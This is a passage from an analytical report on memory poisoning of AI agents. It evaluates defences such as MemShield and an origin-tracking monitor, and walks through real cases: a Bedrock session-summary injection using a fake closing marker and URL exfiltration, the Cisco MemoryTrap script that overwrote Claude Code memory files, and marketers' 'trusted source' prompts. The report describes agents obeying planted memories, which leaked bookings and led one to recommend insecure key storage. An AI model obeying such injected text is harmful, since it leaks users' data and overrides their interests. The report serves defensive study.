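| Model | Records considered | Stored | Of these, poisoned | Trust score of stored records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 82 | 54 | 1.0 for all |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no poisoned records because the defence let no records in at all. With Gemini, two-thirds of the stored records were poisoned, and every one had the highest possible score. When Sunil and colleagues simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of them.

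The guard could check answers against the dataset's correct ones, which few deployed systems could do. It still failed, probably because a plausible justification in the attacker's text can sway the guard, just as it can sway a model that rates importance.

Letting trust decline with age doesn't help distinguish poisoned records from true ones. If both start with the same score on the same day, their scores decline together, and a poisoned record added later would score higher than the true one. A note about a nut allergy would also lose trust every month, although the allergy hasn't changed.

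### Comparing the records that come back together

A single record's metadata may look ordinary even when several records together look suspicious. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describe a defence that looks for signs of coordination among the retrieved records. Each record has a writer, a time and a context tag, such as the session it came from. The program calculates three numbers:

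- the share of pairs of records written within a short time of each other;
- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records;
- the share of records that have the most common context tag.

In one example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, and the program retrieves four records. Three contain the answer yes, come from the same writer, and were written within four seconds of each other. The fourth is a dictionary-style entry from a different writer. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time (0.50), there are two writers for four records (0.50), and three records share a tag (0.75). A formula combines these numbers into a score of 0.91, above the limit of 0.78, so the program flags the batch without calling a language model.

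If the metadata check finds nothing, a language model judges each record separately. Across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, the judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average. The metadata check caught 99%, and adding the judge left that figure unchanged.

Two of the other results look less impressive on closer inspection. In the abstract, Deshmukh and Das write that the false alarm rate stays within a calculated bound of about 8.2%, but the slides give an average of 9.6%, and 23 of the 48 combinations exceed 10%. The bound covers only the judge, and the metadata check adds its own false alarms. The slides also report 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. But in the published algorithm, the judge examines every batch that the first check doesn't flag, and two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned. In a system where nearly all batches are clean, the judge would examine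 nearly all of them, so most of the reduction would disappear.

Attackers can also avoid the pattern. MemShield caught 73% of poisoned batches when attackers used different writers, 87% when they spread the records over time, and 47% when they evaded all three signals at once. It does not cover attacks that need only one record, like most of the false preferences in Pulipaka and colleagues' study.

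The larger uncertainty is whether MemShield would work on personal memory. The clean batches in these tests came from general question sets and a collection of code, where records have many writers, but a personal assistant mostly stores what one user told it. If the user spent an evening planning a trip to Lisbon, a question about the trip would retrieve several records with the same writer and session and nearly the same time. MemShield might flag these as an attack, and the slides include no test on such a memory. The method looks more suitable for a store that many people write to.

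### Defences against a single hostile email

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested several other defences with WhisperBench, a benchmark of 108 email attacks. In each attack, the attacker sends one email to a real mail server, where it sits among harmless ones. The whole attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, reveals nothing to the user and later acts on the memory in a new session. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the emails, using a simulated agent and 52 of the cases. The main results come from the other 56. Without a defence, the whole attack succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the mail on a schedule, and in 75.0% when the user asked it to.

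In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues write that content tags, memory filters and instructions in the prompt reduce injection without eliminating it. Their defence experiments cover three other methods and one instruction, so they don't measure how often attacks still succeed against tags or memory filters.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Inspects each incoming email | Missed 91.6% of attacks |
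| Meta-SecAlign | A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content | Stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases |
| AgentDoG, on OpenClaw | Audits everything the agent did | Missed 93.5% of attacks |
| AgentDoG, on Claude Code | Audits everything the agent did | Missed 40.4% of attacks |

Only the second result measures how often the attack got through to memory, and there is no figure for the same model without the special training. The others are miss rates. If DataSentinel misses 91.6% of hostile emails, it can lower the attack rate by at most about eight percentage points. For most of these tests, the percentages fit totals of around 108 cases better than 56, so the tests probably include cases MemGhost saw in training, which would make the defences look worse.

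The instruction had the clearest effect. The user asked the agent to check the mail and to report what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | Stored, without → with instruction | Whole attack, without → with | Acted on later, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% → 67.9% | 75.0% → 1.8% | 48.2% |
| HERMES, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% → 87.5% | 51.8% → 3.6% | 78.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% → 94.6% | 71.4% → 19.6% | 87.5% |
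| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% → 33.9% | 48.2% → 23.2% | 33.9% |

The full attack succeeded much less often, mainly because the agents now told the user something revealing. They still stored most of the false memories on three of the four set-ups, and those memories still changed their later behavior. The instruction therefore protects users only if they read the agent's report, notice the unexpected memory and delete it, which won't happen when the agent checks mail on a schedule and nobody reads its answer.

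Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, but they note that mail programs usually give the agent the sender's name from the "From" line without the technical evidence that it is genuine. Even a message that passes every check may come from a hijacked account. The label "email, outside sender" is therefore fairly safe, while "email from Halden Supplies" names a sender the program can't confirm.

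### How an untrusted source can become a trusted one

Even a correct label can be lost when the system turns one record into another. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and distinguishes three ways it can happen.

Injected text can get past source and trust labels in three ways. First, the agent may summarise the hostile text. If a web page tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up, and the agent saves the idea as a note in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own work. Extracted preferences can similarly be stored without a record of who expressed them. Second, the text may arrive through a trusted tool. If a company's search tool returns text that an attacker wrote, the program may label the result as coming from the tool without recording who wrote it. Third, the attacker may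 plant the same claim in several places, so that a system that checks whether sources agree finds that they do.

Louck argues that these tricks defeat two kinds of defence. One judges a record by its content, which a summary can make look harmless. The other tracks a record's lineage, meaning the older records it came from, and a paraphrase can break that connection. Karunanidhi assumes that the attacker can't raise a record's trust level, but acknowledges that Louck's argument challenges this assumption.

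### Fixing the origin at the moment of writing

Louck's remedy is a separate program, called a monitor, which records every memory's origin when the agent stores it. The monitor takes the origin from the channel and never from the text. It then applies three rules:

1. A record from an untrusted channel can't justify a consequential action, such as a payment, a changed setting or sending data out.
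2. Anything derived from an untrusted record is also untrusted. This includes the agent's summaries and the results of trusted tools that received untrusted input.
3. An action based on an untrusted value can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves that exact action.

In the Halden example, the assistant could read the email with new bank details and save a note about it. It couldn't pay the new account until, for example, the company's supplier register and the bank both confirmed the account, or the user approved that specific payment to that account. A planted second email wouldn't count as confirmation. If the account changed after the user approved the payment, the approval would lapse.

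Louck compared this design with simpler versions of other defences on eight models. The two right-hand columns show how often the agent carried out legitimate actions based on outside information without asking the user.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Legitimate action, confirmed | Legitimate action, unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
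| Trust score from content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Protection within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow almost directly from the design. The benchmark gives the monitor the true origin of each record, and the monitor blocks every unconfirmed action based on an untrusted value, so it has little chance to fail. The rival defences are also short rules that Louck wrote to represent each approach. The trust-score rule accepts an action if any supporting record looks harmless or if two records agree, and laundering produces records that meet these conditions.

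In additional tests, a language model judged the records by content, but no threshold gave both safety and usefulness. At the strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded, and keeping that rate below 5% meant blocking two-thirds of legitimate actions. A stricter lineage rule, which refused any record of unclear origin, stopped attacks through summaries, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still succeeded.

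Louck also ran the monitor with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The attack succeeded in 50.0% of 96 runs without the monitor and in none with it. The labels survived because the monitor kept them in its own list, where Mem0 couldn't change them. A developer who stores source fields this way doesn't have to rely on the extraction model to copy them.

Louck also proves that, in a small model with three memory records and at most two sessions, a defence that decides by content or lineage can always be tricked, while one that decides by origin cannot. A program checked the proof by going through every state of the model. The extension to memories of any size relies partly on an argument made by hand.

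This protection depends on correct channel labels and independent sources. In Louck's tests, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. A monitor that simply counted sources failed just as often when the two shared a provider. Louck's version treats such sources as one, but the developer has to know about the connection first.

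The second rule may also cause problems in practice. When an assistant summarises the day's mail, its note is derived from outside messages, so the whole note becomes untrusted, including anything the user's colleagues confirmed by phone. An agent that reads mail and web pages all day could end up with few notes it can act on alone. It would then have to ask the user often, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Louck hasn't measured how often routine actions have two independent trusted sources.

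The monitor must also identify which memory supplied the value in a proposed action. In some of Louck's tests it did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The monitor could also miss an account number that a model assembled from several fragments.

Finally, the monitor controls only the agent's actions. It still lets untrusted memories into the agent's answers, along with their source, and Louck reports that false answers remained common under every defence tested. Karunanidhi's attack, which only makes the assistant give wrong answers, would still work. The assistant could tell the user that Halden invoices now fall due after 14 days, and the user might believe it and approve the payment.

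## Have injected memories been found in products people use?

The studies so far attacked agents that researchers had set up for the purpose. Security companies have also tested commercial products, and a few reports describe attempted attacks on the public. The demonstrations came first. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted memories could make ChatGPT leak a user's later conversations. By August 2026, researchers had also demonstrated memory poisoning on Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

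### A session summary on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a test of Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read web pages. The researchers kept Amazon's default prompts and gave every user a separate memory, but left Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter against injected instructions, switched off.

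When a session ends, Bedrock has a language model summarise it under named topics. The default prompt requires at least two topics, "user goals" and "assistant actions", and instructs the model never to forget any detail. Bedrock stores every topic in the summary for as long as the developer chooses, up to 365 days. In later sessions, it copies the summary into the system instructions of the orchestration prompt, which governs how the agent plans its work.

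In the test, the user asked the assistant to look at a web page about national parks. The page also contained text invisible to a human reader. The summarising model receives web pages as part of the conversation, between two markers. The attacker's text included a fake closing marker, so the text after it looked like part of Amazon's instructions for writing the summary. An invented exchange between user and assistant then repeated the attacker's instruction.

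The model kept "user goals" and "assistant actions" accurate and put the instruction under a third topic it invented, such as "validation goal". Several days later, the user came back to book a trip. The agent made the booking and sent the booking details to the attacker by adding them to a web address and opening it. The user saw nothing odd in either session. The assistant's answer in the first session left out the hidden text because that text was addressed to the summarising model and was unrelated to the user's question.

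The schema made this easier because it set a minimum number of topics but no maximum. A program could accept only the two expected topic names and discard the rest, without calling a model. The attacker could respond by asking for the instruction to go under "user goals", where it would look even more like the user's own wish. The summarising model also receives earlier summaries, so it might copy a planted topic into new ones, where it would remain after the original expires. Unit 42 did not test either possibility.

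Amazon reviewed the work before publication and replied that developers can easily prevent the attack by enabling Guardrails. Unit 42 doesn't consider the attack a flaw in Bedrock, and agrees that Guardrails and an optional check on user input would mitigate it. But Unit 42 reports no test with either protection enabled. The input check seems unlikely to help much alone, since the user's message was an ordinary request to read a page. The report also gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a minimally protected agent, but not how often.

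### Memory files in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes on the user's preferences and projects in files named MEMORY.md. In the version Cisco tested, it always copied the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt.

The attack began when the user asked Claude Code to set up a software project they had downloaded. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. The package manager, npm, lets a package run a script during installation, and this script overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting to add text to the context before every prompt, and made sure memory would turn back on if the user had disabled it.

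A script wrote the file directly, so no extraction step or importance score could have stopped it. In nearly all the attacks described so far, a language model decided what to store.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a certain phrase, and Claude complied on every prompt. The researchers then presented insecure coding habits as mandatory project requirements. When they asked where to keep the secret key for an online service, Claude recommended a source file that would become part of the project's shared code. It advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

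Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the Cisco researchers, names the finding MemoryTrap and calls the change the right fix for the attack path they found. The fix changes how much authority a memory has when the model reads it, but a script can presumably still write to the file. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

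Anthropic's position is defensible, because a script with those rights could steal the secret key itself. But unlike a one-time theft, a poisoned memory can keep influencing the code that the user writes months later. The researchers don't report repeating the test on the new version, so it is unclear how much less Claude Code obeys a poisoned memory outside the system prompt.

Later accounts somewhat overstate what the test showed. The introduction to *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), a Help Net Security interview with the same researcher, says MemoryTrap shows how one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Cisco's own report demonstrates an effect across projects and sessions on one machine and mentions team members only as people who might be affected.

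### "Summarize with AI" links

The best evidence that memory injection is used outside laboratories involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies have begun to put memory instructions into "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Clicking the button opens an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, with a prompt already filled in from the link's web address. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

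Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies (the report's opening gives "over 50" prompts, in 14 industries). All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or finance sites. The most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store in memory. Free, publicly available software creates such links, and its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

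These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or whether any later recommendation changed. In a demonstration with a fictional website, it does show one assistant's list of saved memories after a click, which includes the site as a trusted source. Microsoft adds that results vary by assistant and have changed over time. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a contract because of a planted memory is hypothetical.

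The counts could also understate how common the practice is. They cover only links sent by email, and many of the buttons are presumably on web pages that nobody emails. Each different prompt also counts once however many people received it, so 50 prompts could mean 50 clicks or a million.

Microsoft says that it has added protections to Copilot and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occur. The protections include filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and a page where users can see and delete what Copilot has saved. The page may be the most useful here, because "remember this site as a trusted source" is an ordinary request, and a filter that blocked every such request would also block genuine ones.

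### Advertisers and criminals

O'Flaherty (November 2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly. That judgment comes from one named practitioner, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia. It needn't conflict with Microsoft's finding, since the people behind the links were marketers at legitimate firms. Someone who tracks criminal groups could see little memory poisoning even while marketers attempt it openly.

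Kasabji's view is plausible but would be hard to confirm. Threat intelligence depends largely on incidents that somebody notices, and a user whose assistant favours one invoicing tool has no obvious reason to report it. A planted memory that made the assistant send out private data might be easier to detect, if the company's network logs showed the traffic.

Some attackers also seem to have adopted the idea by February 2026. That month, VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, listed five techniques that it was seeing abused through skills, the add-ons that users install in the agent OpenClaw. One was persistence through what VirusTotal calls a "memory implant". The list gives little indication of how common this technique is.

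Other real-world attacks use files that agents load automatically but that are not memory records. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case from October 2026 in which the company Forever Security says it found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with this name as instructions, and the instructions in this one were to install malware and send out login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and it later reproduced it on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It suspects that a website put the file in the folder through the browser.

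Tenable, another security company, describes attacks on the settings files of coding agents. A poisoned settings file has the same schema as a clean one and differs only in the command it runs, so a program that only checks that every field is present and well formed would accept both.

The hostile AGENTS.md file affects an agent much as the overwritten memory file did in Cisco's test. But no agent had saved it in an earlier session, so counting such cases as memory poisoning would overstate how often agents store hostile text themselves.

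### Asking for a favourable label

The advertisers' prompts use the phrase "trusted source", and if the assistant saves it, the record contains its own trust label. Several prompts also name the subjects on which the assistant should rely on the company, such as cryptocurrency or event planning. In a memory store that ranks records by similarity, those words would work like a topic tag.

The attackers in the other two cases also claimed a favourable status for their text. The table's last column gives the channel that a program would detect when the text entered memory.

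| Case | Status claimed | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock summary | A goal of the session | A web page, read through the agent's tool |
| "Summarize with AI" link | A source the user trusts | The user's own message |
| Claude Code memory file | A requirement of the project | A script running as the user |

A trust label based on the channel, like the one Karunanidhi tested, would mark only the web page as untrusted. The label would also have to carry over into the summary, as it does under Louck's monitor. The link avoids the label because one click submits the attacker's words as the user's input.

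A developer could close this gap with fairly little work, because the assistant can detect whether a prompt came from a web address or was typed by the user. The assistant could treat the pre-filled text as outside content, or save nothing from it until the user confirms. Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot's separation of user instructions from outside content covers pre-filled prompts.

Microsoft points out that an assistant that considers a website authoritative may also trust the comments and forum posts on it. A stranger could then post text that the assistant trusts without altering the assistant's memory. A trust label for a whole site is therefore too broad, even if the user asked for it.

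Microsoft didn't test whether the phrase "trusted source" makes an assistant more likely to follow a saved recommendation.

Vendors now recommend stricter checks on what enters memory. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grades memory security on a scale, and at the second level a program checks the type, length and format of each record before storing it. A record that calls a company a trusted source would pass these checks. Microsoft advises developers to log every change to memory and where it came from, which helps an administrator find and undo a poisoned record once someone suspects it.

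According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on", would raise the score, as would a supplier the agent had never encountered. But genuine users also say "from now on", and the fraudulent email about Halden Supplies contains no such phrase. The program would also hold back any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it, so if the assistant had already stored the 30-day payment terms, the email's claim of 14 days would need the user's approval.
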